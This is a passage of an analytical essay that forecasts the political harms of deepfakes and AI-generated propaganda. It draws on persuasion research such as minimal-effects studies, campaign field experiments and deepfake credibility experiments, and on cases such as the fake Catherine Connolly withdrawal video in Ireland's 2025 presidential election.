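# Forecasting the harms of synthetic media from evidence on how weakly persuasion works

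## What is being forecast, and what would count as harm?

Synthetic media are text, images, audio and video that artificial intelligence has made or altered. A deepfake is a synthetic image, video or audio clip in which a real person appears to say or do something they did not. Both have become ordinary campaign material. Political advertisers spent millions of dollars on AI-generated ads before the American midterm elections of November 2026. eNCA's *AI ad blitz distorts US midterms* (2026) opens with one that showed a Senate candidate laughing at cards reading "Death to America".

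People disagree about how much synthetic media will damage politics. Some base their forecasts on past evidence about persuasion. Since the 1940s, social scientists have found that campaigns and media usually change few people's minds, and only by a little, a finding they call minimal effects. If ordinary propaganda works so weakly, synthetic propaganda may not work much better. How good that forecast is depends on what one means by harm, and a small case from Ireland shows that the word covers several different things.

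### A fake withdrawal

Ireland elected a president on Friday 24 October 2025. On the Tuesday evening before the vote, a Facebook account called RTÉ News AI posted a video styled as a bulletin from RTÉ, the state broadcaster. An artificial copy of a well-known newsreader announced that the front-runner, Catherine Connolly, had left the race. A fake Connolly confirmed it "with great regret". A copy of RTÉ's political correspondent then told viewers that Friday's election was cancelled and that Connolly's rival, Heather Humphreys, had won automatically. *Meta removes AI video purporting to show Catherine Connolly quitting presidential race* (The Irish Times, 2025) reports that the clip stayed up for almost 12 hours and drew nearly 30,000 views and nearly 200 shares before Meta, Facebook's owner, removed the account. A poll the week before had put Connolly ahead by 38% to 20%. She won with 63%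 of first-preference votes.

That clip could have done harm through four channels. The most familiar is belief change, in which a message changes someone's beliefs, attitudes or voting intentions. A Connolly supporter who thought the bulletin was real might have stayed at home on Friday instead of voting. RTÉ's *Fresh AI concerns after quality of election deepfake* noted that some commenters under the video dismissed it and others seemed to believe it, but their comments are weak evidence that Connolly lost votes.

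Confusion is a different harm, in which people become less able, or less willing, to tell true content from false. Barry Scannell, a lawyer on the Irish government's AI advisory council, saw the clip in its first hours and found it so convincing that he went to RTÉ's website to check. He got the right answer, but someone who tires of checking may stop believing bulletins altogether, including real ones. To measure confusion, researchers therefore have to show people genuine items as well as fakes, because a person who calls everything fake will catch every fake. They are measuring discernment, the ability to believe true content more than false content. Researchers at Utah Valley University ran such a test in autumn 2024, and Amacher (2026) reports that most participants could not reliably tell the two apart. KSL's *AI deepfake media can sway public opinion as effectively as real media* reports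 that almost 60% of those who saw a deepfake called it real, while viewers recognised real videos as authentic only 50% of the time. Because participants also did poorly on real videos, the results look more like guessing than gullibility.

The liar's dividend is the benefit a person gains by dismissing true evidence as fake. A person can gain it even if no deepfake has fooled anybody. Connolly was telling the truth when she called the video malicious and said she was "absolutely still a candidate" (Carey, 2025, *AI deepfake video disrupts Irish presidential race*). But if a genuine and damaging recording of some candidate had surfaced on the Thursday, that candidate could have issued much the same denial, and voters who remembered Tuesday's fake would have had a reason to accept it.

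The last harm is targeted harassment, the use of synthetic media to humiliate, threaten or silence a particular person. The Connolly clip was fairly mild, but the same tools could have put her in a degrading scene that hurt her even if every viewer knew it was false. In the week of the Irish vote, Andrew Cuomo's campaign for mayor of New York posted and quickly deleted an AI video that showed his opponent, Zohran Mamdani, eating rice with his hands and portrayed Mamdani's supporters as criminals. The video was insulting even to viewers who knew it was fake. The victim need not be a candidate. In October 2026 a fake newscast attacking Sherrod Brown, a Senate candidate in Ohio, used the name and picture of Haya Akbik, who had been an intern in Brown's office years earlier. "It's my name, it's my reputation," Akbik told the Associated Press, in MPR News' *Disinformation videos, likely from Russia,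 are exploiting real people* (2026).

| Harm channel | Who suffers | Must a fake deceive anyone? | What to count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief change | Candidates, and voters who act on a falsehood | Usually, though a one-sided argument made of true facts can also move votes | Votes and shifts in attitude |
| Confusion | The public, including people who never saw the fake | Not necessarily; hearing about fakes may be enough | Trust and discernment |
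| Liar's dividend | Voters, and whoever the truth would have helped | No; the false denial does the deceiving | Scandals that go unpunished |
| Targeted harassment | The person in the fake | No | Victims |

Whether the deepfake video in the Irish presidential election counts as harm depends on whether one measures exposure or votes. The OECD, an intergovernmental body that logs AI incidents, classed it as harm that had already happened because many people viewed and shared it (*AI Deepfake Video Disrupts Irish Presidential Election*, 2025). But Connolly beat Humphreys by about 489,000 first preferences, so even if each of the 30,000 Facebook views had come from a different Connolly supporter who then stayed at home, her lead would have shrunk by about 6%. Views of copies on X would add to the 30,000, but hardly enough to matter.

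Trust is harder to measure. *Presidential Election Study Gives Insights on Voter and Non-Voter Motivations and Experiences* (2026), from Ireland's electoral commission, Coimisiún Toghcháin, reports a survey of the same 1,312 people three times around the election. After the vote, 84% agreed that elections follow the law and 72% thought them well managed, and some of these measures of trust had fallen since the general election of November 2024. The survey cannot show whether the deepfake contributed to that fall. It may have had other causes, since 69% of respondents were unhappy with the choice of candidates and 12% of ballots were invalid. The sample may also have included too few people who saw the clip. If 30,000 of Ireland's 3.6 million registered voters saw it on Facebook, a sample of 1,312 would contain about eleven of them.

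### How researchers measure persuasion

Random assignment avoids this problem. Researchers let chance decide who receives a message, then ask everyone the same question. On average, those who received it and those who did not should differ only in the message, so the message caused any gap in their answers beyond what luck would produce. The average gap in attitude or vote is the persuasion effect. Because it is an average, it can hide people moving in opposite directions. An effect of 2 percentage points might mean that the message won over two people in a hundred, or that it won over five and pushed three the other way.

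Some researchers measure changes in votes in percentage points, so a rise in support from 50% to 52% is a gain of 2 points. Others ask people to rate a candidate or a policy on a scale. To compare results from different scales, researchers divide the shift by the standard deviation (SD), which measures how spread out the answers are. A one-point shift therefore counts for more when nearly everyone gives the same answer than when answers vary widely.

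An effect on a rating scale can be converted into votes. Suppose people rate a candidate from 0 to 100, and the ratings form a bell curve with an average of 50 and an SD of 20, so that about two-thirds of people fall between 30 and 70. A message that raises every rating by one point has an effect of 1 ÷ 20, or 0.05 SD. If people vote for the candidate when their rating is above 50, half of them would have done so before the message. The message raises everyone between 49 and 50 above that threshold. They make up about 2% of people, so the candidate gains 2 percentage points, or 20 votes for every 1,000 people who got the message. In a close race, multiplying the effect in SDs by 40 gives the approximate gain in percentage points. In a lopsided race the gain is smaller because fewer people are near the threshold. Where 90% already back the candidate, the same 0.05 SD adds less than one percentage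 point. The conversion probably overstates the effect on votes, since people can warm to a candidate and still vote for their usual party.

The setting of the test also matters. A survey experiment puts the message inside a questionnaire, where participants can hardly avoid it, and usually records their answers minutes later. Biddle, Chernykh and Sanhueza Petrarca (2025), in *AI-Generated Political Information and Democracy*, planned one for about 3,500 Australian adults, using short invented scenarios to see how the use of AI affects confidence in elections. It measures trust, so it is more relevant to confusion than to votes. A field experiment randomises who receives a message in everyday life. For example, a campaign might randomly choose which houses its canvassers visit and later poll both the visited and unvisited households. Field experiments are slower and more expensive, but they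 let people ignore the message, as they do in everyday life.

To estimate votes from an effect measured in a questionnaire, forecasters multiply that effect by two further quantities, reach and persistence. Reach is the share of a population that receives the message. The Facebook clip reached under 1% of Irish voters, partly because officials noticed it quickly. Art O'Leary, who heads the electoral commission, told a parliamentary committee that his staff caught it "within minutes" (RTÉ, *Tackling AI deepfakes like 'whack-a-mole'*), although Facebook took most of a night to act. A year later, deepfakes of James Talarico, a Senate candidate in Texas, drew close to a million views, as Koithan (2026) reported from the *New York Times* in *Covert Russian election interference group targets James Talarico with disinformation campaign*. That count includes repeat viewers and people who cannot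 vote in Texas, so it is more an upper limit on reach than a measure of it. Persistence is the share of a persuasion effect that remains after a given time. If a 2-point gain has shrunk to 1 point after a fortnight, persistence is 50%. A fake that appears three days before a vote loses less of its effect before polling day than one that appears in the summer.

Forecasters also need a base rate to start from, meaning how often, or how strongly, something has happened in similar past cases. A single election makes a poor base rate, because nobody knows how it would have gone without the fake. In September 2023, just before Slovakia's general election, fake audio circulated of the party leader Michal Šimečka talking about rigging the vote and raising the price of beer. Šimečka lost, and many people worried that the clips had lost him votes. Connolly faced a better fake and won easily. A large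 collection of randomised tests gives a far better base rate, which forecasters can then adjust for whatever is new about AI.

### Where minimal effects came from

The view that persuasion is usually weak developed in reaction to an earlier belief that it was enormously powerful. According to the magic bullet theory, a message goes straight into its audience and everyone reacts in much the same way. Many people thought this was confirmed in October 1938, when some American listeners took Orson Welles's radio play of *The War of the Worlds* for news of a Martian invasion. *Milestones in Mass Communication Research* (Lowery and De Fleur, 1983) credits the episode with strengthening a "legacy of fear" about the media. But the psychologist Hadley Cantril studied the audience and found that fright depended on listeners' critical ability, education, religion and personality. Lazarsfeld, Berelson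 and Gaudet then studied voters in one Ohio county during the 1940 presidential campaign. *Erie County Study, 1940* (Lazarsfeld, Berelson and Gaudet, 2006), the archived record of their data, describes a core group of 600 voters whom they interviewed every month from May to November. They interviewed three more groups of about 600 again only once, to check whether repeated questioning changed people's answers. *Panelové šetření* (Jeřábek, 2000), a Czech study of the research, reports that 49% of voters had chosen by May and never moved, 28% began undecided and settled on a party, 15% wavered and came back, and 8% switched sides. Most of the undecided ended up where their social background would have predicted. The campaign rarely converted voters, and mainly brought out their existing leanings, which the three researchers called activation, or strengthened choices they had already made, which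 they called reinforcement.

In 1960 the sociologist Joseph Klapper reviewed decades of research in *The Effects of Mass Communication*. He concluded, according to Papacharissi's summary in *Uses and Gratifications*, that the media have less power than the average citizen supposes and that their effects are minor and depend on many other factors. He left room for slow and indirect influence. Klapper (1963) added that mass communication is "rarely, if ever, the prime mover" and tends to reinforce what its audience is already disposed to think. Klapper had "codified the field", in the words of the sociologist Elihu Katz, and limited effects became its dominant model. Modern campaign experiments have since measured the size of these effects.

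The three researchers in Ohio assigned nothing at random. Everyone in the county lived through the same campaign and the same news of war in Europe, so the 8% who switched show how much people changed that year, but not how much any message changed them. By Jeřábek's figures, 6% went from the Democrats to the Republicans and 2% went the other way, a net shift of four points, which is enough to matter in a close election. The researchers also put a condition on their conclusion about reinforcement. They had found weak effects in a contest where voters could hear both sides, and they warned of the danger to opposition parties in countries where one party monopolises the media.

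### The inference from weak persuasion

The argument for the forecast is that attempts to persuade people have usually had weak effects, and synthetic media are another way of attempting it, so they will do little harm. In *Don't Panic (Yet)*, Simon and Altay (2025) defend a more careful version. They argue that people have overestimated the influence of generative AI on election outcomes, and that the outsized effects many predicted for 2024 did not happen. Concluding from this that synthetic media will do little harm requires assuming that votes are the only thing at stake.

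The inference fits belief change best, but even there it rests on assumptions, including that a long conversation with a chatbot works much like a leaflet or a television ad, and that a false report works like an argument. In January 2024, New Hampshire voters received phone calls in which an AI imitation of Joe Biden's voice told Democrats not to vote in the state's primary. A Democrat who obeyed, or a Connolly supporter who stayed at home because she thought the election was off, would not have changed any of her opinions. Research on how firmly people hold their opinions is therefore a weak guide to whether they will believe a false report.

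The inference from weak persuasion to limited harm applies only partly to confusion. Trust in the news is an attitude, so one might reasonably expect a single fake to barely change it. But persuasion experiments usually measure movement towards the position a message argues for, so they could miss a viewer who decides that nothing on a screen is reliable. The inference fits the liar's dividend more awkwardly. A denial is a persuasive message, so weak average effects would suggest that few opponents will accept it. But a politician in a scandal mostly needs to keep existing supporters, and Klapper expected the media to reinforce the views people already hold.

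The inference from weak persuasion to limited harm does not cover targeted harassment. Even if the minimal-effects view were entirely right about Ohio voters, strangers would still be reading claims under Haya Akbik's name that she never made.

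## How much do campaigns and media usually change minds?

In the last two months before an American general election, a leaflet, phone call or doorstep visit from a campaign changes almost nobody's vote. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, Kalla and Broockman (2017) pooled 40 earlier field experiments with nine of their own. In all 49, a real campaign chose the voters and the message. Contact in the last two months gained the campaign an average of 0.13 percentage points, or about one vote for every 800 people contacted. The 95% confidence interval, the range of true effects that the data leave plausible, ran from −0.29 to 0.55 points. Even at the top of that range, a campaign would have to contact about 180 people to gain one vote.

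Older studies of doorstep conversations were too noisy to tell a modest gain from a five-point loss. Kalla and Broockman therefore worked with Working America, which canvasses door to door across the United States. Researchers first invited voters by post to an online survey with dozens of questions on politics, society and culture. Canvassers later visited people who had answered and gave them, at random, either the case for a candidate or a placebo message. Everyone who had come to the door then got a follow-up survey. Voters had little reason to connect the survey with the visit, so they were unlikely to give polite answers to please the canvasser. In four such experiments close to the 2016 election, the visits changed support by −0.005 SD, which is no effect, give or take about two percentage points.

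### Advertising

Kalla and Broockman had very little evidence on television and online advertising, where campaigns spend much of their money. Most of what researchers know about ads comes from survey experiments. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, in *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context* (2020), ran one in each of 29 weeks between March and November 2016. Each week, 1,000 or 2,000 Americans watched either one or two of the week's most prominent presidential ads or a car insurance commercial as a placebo, and then answered questions about the candidates. Across 49 ads and 34,000 people, the average ad moved a candidate's rating by 0.05 points on a five-point scale. It moved voting intentions by 0.7 percentage points, too little to distinguish from zero.

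Coppock and colleagues checked whether that average hid larger effects in opposite directions by comparing Democrats, Republicans and independents, attack ads and positive ones, swing states and safe ones, and the primaries and the general election. They found little difference. Of 59 results on candidates' ratings, only four stood out as large, three of them backfires and one a success. The success was 0.43 points, according to the corrected figures in *Errata On Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020)*. They point out that if journals had published only those four results, theorists would have started explaining what was special about them. A single striking experiment on deepfakes could mislead readers in the same way.

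Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues (2024), in *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters*, avoided the problem by obtaining every relevant experiment that Swayable, a company that tests ads for campaigns, had run in 2018 and 2020, whatever the result. The archive covered 146 experiments on 617 ads from 51 campaigns, with more than 500,000 respondents. Participants watched either an ad or a public service announcement, for example about texting while driving, and then rated from 0 to 10 how likely they were to vote for the candidate. The average ad raised support by 2.3 points in 2018, by 1.2 points in the 2020 races below the presidency, and by 0.8 points in the 2020 presidential race. The last figure is close to the 0.7 points that Coppock and colleagues had found four years earlier. But all the ads came from Democratic or left-leaning groups, and several of the researchers have a financial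 stake in Swayable. The 2018 figure is the least reliable, because people who saw the public service announcement that year were more likely to answer "no opinion" and so drop out of the comparison.

With so many respondents, Hewitt and colleagues could also measure how much the ads differed. The standard deviation of the ads' true effects was about half the average effect, so about two-thirds of the presidential ads had effects between 0.5 and 1.2 points. The team coded the ads for tone, messenger, emotion, production quality and many other features, but these did not help much in predicting an ad's effect. What seemed to work in one set of races usually failed in another, so campaigns have to test their ads. In the team's simulations, a Senate campaign with $5 million to spend wins about 25,000 votes if it runs an untested ad and about 40,000 if it spends part of the money on finding a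 good one. The simulations assume each ad costs $15,000 to make. If AI makes ads much cheaper, campaigns will have more reason to test many versions, although if most versions have small effects, even the best may not persuade many people.

Hewitt and colleagues expect much smaller effects on real audiences, who can ignore an ad. Their simulations use an earlier estimate that television advertising costs a campaign about $200 per vote.

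### Whole campaigns and whole platforms

Field experiments have the opposite problem, because they usually test one extra leaflet or visit, while a real campaign sends many. A pollster compared this to a nutrition study in which "one group ate a single potato chip, the other had none". Aggarwal, Allen and colleagues (2023) avoided the problem in *A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment* by randomising exposure to an entire campaign. Acronym, a left-leaning organisation, spent $8.9 million over the eight months before the 2020 election on online ads against Donald Trump and for Joe Biden in five swing states. It aimed the ads at people who followed politics little and whom its models did not place firmly on either side. About 1.7 million of these people were targeted, receiving an average of 754 ads each, and a control group of 288,000 received none from Acronym.

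Official records show who voted, though not for whom. The campaign changed overall turnout by −0.06 percentage points, effectively nothing. It seems to have raised turnout by 0.4 points among people leaning towards Biden and lowered it by 0.3 points among those leaning towards Trump. Chance would produce a gap that large about one time in 28. The researchers also added this comparison after finding that they lacked party registration for most of the sample, so it is suggestive at best. If the 0.4 points are real, each extra Biden-leaning voter cost about $1,100, given the $4.46 per person in *Errata for A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment*. Aggarwal and colleagues conclude that the $150,000 Russia spent on Facebook ads in 2016 could not plausibly have swung that election through turnout. That argument applies to paid ads, but Russian accounts also posted a great deal for free.

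Acronym's experiment did not show whether the ads changed anyone's choice of candidate. Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) measured votes directly. In 2018, they randomised which areas of Florida were shown a set of Facebook and Instagram ads, about 1.1 million times in total. They compared the Democratic vote share between precincts and found a very small effect.

Academics then worked with Meta on a series of larger experiments around the 2020 election. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), Andrew Guess and colleagues replaced the usual algorithmic feed on Facebook and Instagram with one that showed the newest posts first. Users spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, but after three months the researchers detected no change in their political attitudes. Guess explained in the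 Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?* that, in related experiments, cutting the number of reshared posts or posts from like-minded sources did not change attitudes either.

Allcott, Gentzkow and Mason (2024), in *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election*, had some users switch off their accounts for the six weeks before the vote. These users took less part in politics, mostly online. Those who left Facebook seemed to know less general news and perhaps believed less misinformation. They may also have voted for Trump slightly less often, but that result did not meet the significance threshold set in advance. Effects on turnout, polarisation, opinions of the candidates and trust in the election were all close to zero, with narrow margins of error.

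In a further experiment, Hunt Allcott and colleagues (2025) kept the accounts open and removed only the political ads. In their summary for the Cato Institute, they describe the ads' effect on political outcomes as minimal at most. They calculate that an extra $1,000 spent on the platforms gained a party at most 30 net votes, compared with about 6 for television. The true number for the platforms may well be zero. But because the ads were cheap, a campaign could reasonably buy them even though they had little effect on voters.

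### Why the effects are small

The political scientist John Zaller set out the standard explanation in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992). A message can change a person's opinion only if they receive it, which means noticing and understanding it, and then accept it instead of rejecting it as wrong or hostile. The chance of a change is roughly the chance of receiving the message multiplied by the chance of accepting it once received.

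People who follow politics closely receive most messages but know enough to reject those that clash with their loyalties. People who ignore politics might accept more of the messages they receive, but few reach them. As an invented example, suppose close followers receive 90% of messages and accept 2% of those, so 1.8% of all messages persuade them. If people who ignore politics receive 10% and accept 20%, 2% persuade them. If people in between receive 50% and accept 10%, 5% persuade them. On this account, voters who pay moderate attention are the most persuadable.

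The experiments help to show that persuasion in the last weeks of a general election fails mostly at the second step, acceptance. Canvassers deliver their message in person, and survey experiments come close to guaranteeing that people receive it. In the 2016 ad tests, over 90% of the people shown a campaign ad reported seeing one, compared with 2% to 4% of those who were not. Yet the effects in these experiments were small. For online ads that people scroll past, poor reception probably matters too.

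Settled loyalties explain much of that resistance. On most issues American voters now agree with the party they already support, so a fact about a candidate's policies seldom gives them a reason to switch. They can learn most of what they want to know from the party label on the ballot. For example, in the Working America experiments in North Carolina, canvassers argued about the presidential and Senate races and also left flyers about a state Supreme Court race, in which the ballot showed no party. The conversations had no measurable effect on the two big races, but the flyers raised support for the endorsed judge by 0.18 SD, or about nine percentage points. Some of that gain may not be real, since people could have answered the online survey with the flyer in front of them, but it is hard to explain all of it that way.

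Opposing messages also help explain why late campaigning has so little effect. By October voters have heard both sides' best arguments and kept the ones they care about, so another leaflet reminds them of something they have already weighed. Critics of the early minimal-effects research argued instead that campaigns look weak only because each side's efforts cancel the other's. Kalla and Broockman reply that this cannot explain a zero effect in a randomised experiment, because the opposing campaign does not know who is in the treatment group and cannot aim its reply at them. Voters in these experiments have already heard both sides, so the results are a poor guide to what happens when one party monopolises the media, the case that worried the Ohio researchers.

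### How long an effect lasts

Campaigns tend to lose their early gains. Kalla and Broockman found four studies, two of them their own, in which researchers asked voters about the same message at different times.

| Message and race | Early message, asked soon after | Early message, asked near the election | Message sent near the election |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mail, state legislature | +3.0 points | −0.7 | +1.6 |
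| Television ads, governor of Texas | +5.4 | −0.2 | +1.2 |
| Canvassing, Ohio Senate race, 2016 | +5.9 | −0.2 | −0.8 |
| Canvassing, Washington state legislature, 2015 | +5.8 | +1.9 | not tested |

The early effects in the first column are all statistically significant, meaning larger than luck would usually produce, and none of the others is. The television ads for Rick Perry's campaign for governor lost their effect within a week. Mail, television and canvassing also stopped working when campaigns used them near the election. Most survey experiments belong in the first column because they take place outside a campaign and measure opinions immediately. That is one reason they find more persuasion than there would be on polling day.

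Changes in opinion can last longer on issues that people are not about to vote on. In *Dynamic Persuasion*, Baum, Berinsky and colleagues (2025) had Americans read or watch a single item from a partisan news channel and asked for their views again a week later. People who watched a clip from the left-leaning channel MSNBC in favour of breaking up big technology companies wanted to break up 0.49 more companies, out of a list of nine, than people who watched a cookery clip. A week later the difference was 0.23, nearly half the original effect. An article from the right-leaning Fox News against legalising marijuana still had an effect after two weeks, but a Fox article on technology companies had lost nearly all of its effect after one. *Dynamic Persuasion* also cites an earlier study of newspaper opinion pieces, whose effects fell by about half in ten days and then stayed at that level for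 up to a month.

A fair guess is that about half of a persuasive effect lasts a week or two when the opinion is on an issue that nobody is campaigning about. For a vote in a general election, the share is probably much lower, since the campaign keeps reminding people why they held their old view. Even the figure for issues is rough, because only 38% of the people in one of the experiments by Baum and colleagues came back for the second survey, and 54% in another.

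Baum and colleagues also wanted to know whether repeated doses add up, but they largely gave up on answering this. Their marijuana experiment included people who read partisan articles in two successive weeks, but no combination of articles had more than 148 readers. The data were consistent with two Fox articles having almost six times the effect of one, or a large effect in the opposite direction. The researchers calculated that a proper test would need between about 11,000 and 33,000 people, depending on how many kinds of article it compared, if the second article worked as well as the first. It would need more if the second worked less well, as they expect. The best substitute is Acronym's campaign of 754 ads per person, which suggests that repeated doses do little for turnout in a presidential race. None of these experiments rules out slow accumulation over years.

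### Where persuasion works better

The same kinds of contact work much better when voters have no party label to go by. Kalla and Broockman found an average gain of 3.2 points (confidence interval 1.4 to 5.0) across 23 results from ballot measures, in which citizens vote directly on a law or policy. The evidence is less broad than that count suggests, because 12 of the results come from a single study of mail. Those 12 average about 2 points, while several canvassing and phone campaigns gained 3 to 6.

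In primaries, where a party's supporters choose its candidate, the average gain is 4.5 points, but the interval runs from −1.4 to 10.4. That average comes from only seven results, ranging from 0.4 points for automated phone calls to 42 points for in-person visits by a candidate, and the 42 could easily be mostly noise. One of the more convincing results comes from the 2015 Democratic primary for mayor of Philadelphia, where Working America's canvassers raised support for their candidate by about 11 points. The estimate was still 9 points about a month later, in the last week of the campaign, but by then the margin of error included zero. The same canvassers gained nothing in the general election the following year, so poor canvassing cannot explain that result.

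Voters are also easier to persuade about candidates they don't know. David Broockman and Joshua Kalla (2023), in *When and Why Are Campaigns' Persuasive Effects Small?*, tested messages about both presidential candidates in 2020. Information about Biden moved voters more than information about Trump, whom most of them had already heard a lot about. Results from the Swayable archive fit this pattern, since ads had the smallest effects in the presidential race. This matters for forecasts about deepfakes because a fabricated scandal about a president has to compete with years of news coverage, while one about a candidate for county office may be the first thing a voter hears about that person.

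Campaigns sometimes find persuadable voters in a general election too. In Oregon in 2008, an abortion-rights group surveyed voters and wrote only to those who shared its view, many of whom did not realise that their Republican senator often opposed abortion rights. The letters moved recipients 3.9 points against the senator. In 2016 Working America used its early experiments to find the voters who responded best, and concentrated on them. Kalla and Broockman estimate that in one state this produced 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than targeting by polls and intuition. They warn that these results could be flukes, and the 2016 estimate comes from tracking voters over time, not from random assignment. The strategy is also expensive, because the campaign must run surveys or experiments before it knows whom to approach.

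The most serious challenge to minimal effects comes from television news. Fox News began broadcasting in October 1996, and local cable companies added it at different times, so by the 2000 election some towns had it and similar towns did not. Stefano DellaVigna and Ethan Kaplan (2007) compared these towns in *The Fox News Effect* and estimated that Fox had raised the Republican share of the presidential vote by 0.4 to 0.7 points where it was available. Many people in those towns never watched, so the effect on viewers must have been larger. They estimated that Fox persuaded between 3% and 28% of its viewers to vote Republican, depending on how one counts the audience. Cable companies did not add Fox at random, so the result depends on the towns having been alike beforehand, and their earlier voting suggests that they were. Half a point can matter in a close election such as that of 2000,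 when George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes.

In September 2020, Broockman and Kalla paid regular Fox News viewers to watch CNN instead for a month (*Consuming Cross-Cutting Media Causes Learning and Moderates Attitudes*, 2025). The viewers learned about events that Fox had hardly covered, and some of their political attitudes became more moderate. So even committed partisans can change their views when the news they watch changes this much. Most went back to Fox when the payments ended, and the changes largely faded.

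I would not treat the Fox findings and the campaign experiments as contradictory.

The campaigns added a little to what voters were already hearing, while Fox changed what its viewers heard every day for years, often with no reply from the other side. A single deepfake is closer to a campaign ad, but a network of AI-written news sites that people read daily would be closer to Fox. Experiments on individuals could miss some of the harm from such a network.

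### Where a forecast should start

The table gives starting points for forecasts, based on these results. Its last column shows the gain on polling day, in percentage points, among people who receive one ordinary message. The ranges are judgements based on the figures beside them, and the researchers did not publish them in this form.

| Contest | What researchers measured | Starting range |
|---|---|---|
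| Presidential election, last two months | About 0.1 in field experiments across all general elections; 0.7 to 0.8 in survey experiments | 0 to 0.5 points |
| Other general elections, last two months | The same field average; 1.2 to 2.3 in survey experiments | 0 to 1 |
| Any general election, message sent months ahead | Roughly 2 to 3 at first, near zero by polling day | 0 to 1 |
| Ballot measures | 3.2 on average, about 2 for mail | 1.5 to 5 |
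| Primaries and races without party labels | 4.5 on average, with an interval that includes zero | 1 to 5, occasionally 10 |

Within each range, a forecaster should start with a higher estimate if voters know little about the candidate, if the message contains information new to them, if nobody is answering it, or if it arrives only days before the vote. The ranges come from ordinary campaign messages, so researchers need separate experiments to estimate the effects of fabricated reports and AI chatbots.

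## Do deepfakes and AI-written propaganda persuade more than older kinds of falsehood?

Forgers, impersonators and hired writers spread political lies long before AI, so a forecast of harm depends on how much AI adds. People who expect it to add a lot usually point to the quality of AI writing, the tailoring of messages to each recipient, or the realism of deepfakes, which look and sound like proof. AI also makes propaganda cheaper to produce, so there may be more of it. Researchers have tested these claims mostly with single messages that people watch or read once and cannot reply to.

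### Realism

In *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media*, Barari, Lucas and Munger tested the same lie in several formats. They hired a professional impersonator of Elizabeth Warren, a senator who had run for the 2020 Democratic presidential nomination, and filmed the impersonator making remarks that could plausibly have embarrassed her. They turned the performance into a deepfake video, an audio clip, a text headline and an openly comic skit. In autumn 2020 they showed 5,724 Americans a news feed of real stories. Some feeds also contained one version of the scandal, and others contained a genuine attack ad against Warren.

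A political deepfake video fooled 42% of the people who saw it, according to Washington University in St. Louis' *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds*. A fake audio version fooled 44% and a headline 42%. In an early draft of the study, reported by Nieman Lab, 47% believed the deepfake, but 30% believed the same story as a skit, so many of the 47% would probably have believed almost any version of it. Republicans believed the deepfake more often than Democrats did, and a fake that mainly convinces people who already oppose its target loses that target few votes.

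Believing that a scandal happened is different from thinking worse of the politician. In the draft, people who saw the deepfake rated Warren 4.5 points lower on a 100-point scale than people who saw no scandal. The deepfake lowered her rating by 2.9 points more than the headline did and 2.6 points more than the audio. Barari and colleagues treated those gaps as no real difference, because chance alone would produce gaps that large about six times in a hundred for the headline and nine for the audio. But the same figures would fit a video that does almost three times as much damage as a headline. Dan (2025), in *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat*, tested fakes about sex, corruption and prejudice with 2,085 people and found that the videos did substantial damage to reputations while text-only fakes did not. By contrast, PsyPost reported a test by Gillian Murphy and colleagues under the title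 *Homemade political deepfakes can fool voters but may not beat plain text*.

I think video is no better than text at making people believe a story, and perhaps somewhat better at making them dislike the person in it. In the Warren experiment, the deepfake did not hurt her significantly more than the ordinary attack ad. A forecaster estimating the harm of a deepfake scandal can therefore start from the expected harm of an attack ad on the same politician.

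In a Dutch experiment, *Do (Microtargeted) Deepfakes Have Real Effects on Political Attitudes?*, Dobber, Metoui and colleagues (2020) trained software on about 25 hours of footage of a leading Christian Democrat and made a five-second clip in which he seemed to joke, "But, as Christ would say: don't crucify me for it." Viewers rated him 0.31 points lower on a seven-point scale than people who saw the original footage. That is about 0.3 SD, large by the standards of campaign ads, but with only 278 participants the true effect could be anywhere from under 0.1 to over 0.5. Ratings of his party did not clearly change. Dobber and colleagues acknowledge that his mouth sometimes moved like a ventriloquist's dummy, yet only twelve participants said that someone had probably manipulated the video. The experiment had no text version, so it did not test whether the video did more harm than a written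 rumour.

A deepfake can make people think less of a politician even when they doubt the clip. Michael Hameleers and colleagues showed over 3,000 Americans and Dutch people either a genuine speech or a deepfake, including one of Nancy Pelosi sympathising with the rioters who stormed the Capitol. Petrova (2026) reports in *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* that viewers found the fakes far less believable than the real speeches, but their opinion of the politicians still fell. It fell most among people who had liked them, since opponents already thought poorly of them. Dobber and colleagues found the reverse, with no effect on people who had voted for the politician's party, perhaps because their deepfake contained a bad pun, which supporters may forgive more easily than a speech against their beliefs. In the Hameleers study, viewers' own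 political beliefs did not change, and most of the damage to the politicians had faded by the end of the week. The effect of a single fake is therefore probably short-lived unless something keeps the story going.

### Would better video persuade more?

Those clips were crude by current standards. *DF26* (2026), a collection of videos for testing deepfake detectors, includes clips from recent generators that differ drastically from the older face swaps. *Sure Enough to Share?* (2026) studied how well people recognised videos made with Sora 2, Veo 3 and Midjourney about health, the environment and entertainment, and whether they would share them. Neither measured changes in political views.

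Genuine footage offers an indirect answer, because a perfect deepfake would be indistinguishable from it. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, filmed an actor as John Carter, a fictional local official who admits in a bar that he took a bribe. They made a second version by swapping in another actor's face. Participants rated Carter's guilt from −3 (definitely not guilty) to +3 (definitely guilty), with 0 meaning "impossible to say". Among those who saw no warning, the average rating was 2.18 for the real video and 2.14 for the deepfake. In a later experiment, a vegan influencer confessed to eating meat. This time the researchers generated the fake from a single three-minute video of the actor, and 88% of those who watched it believed the confession because of the video, compared with 83% of those who watched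 the real one.

The older deepfakes therefore had almost no room to improve when nobody had raised viewers' suspicions. The groups had only 37 to 60 people each, and viewers had no previous opinion of Carter or the influencer. Better generators may matter more for famous politicians, whose voices and manner people know. *Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video* reports that people distinguish real from fabricated speeches more easily on video than in a transcript. If they do this by noticing flaws in the picture or sound, this advantage will shrink as the flaws disappear.

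### Fakes that viewers know are fake

Many lawmakers hope that labels will solve the problem. The European Union's AI Act requires people who make deepfakes with AI to disclose that the content is artificial. Clark and Lewandowsky tested whether people disregard a video once they know it is fake, as such rules assume.

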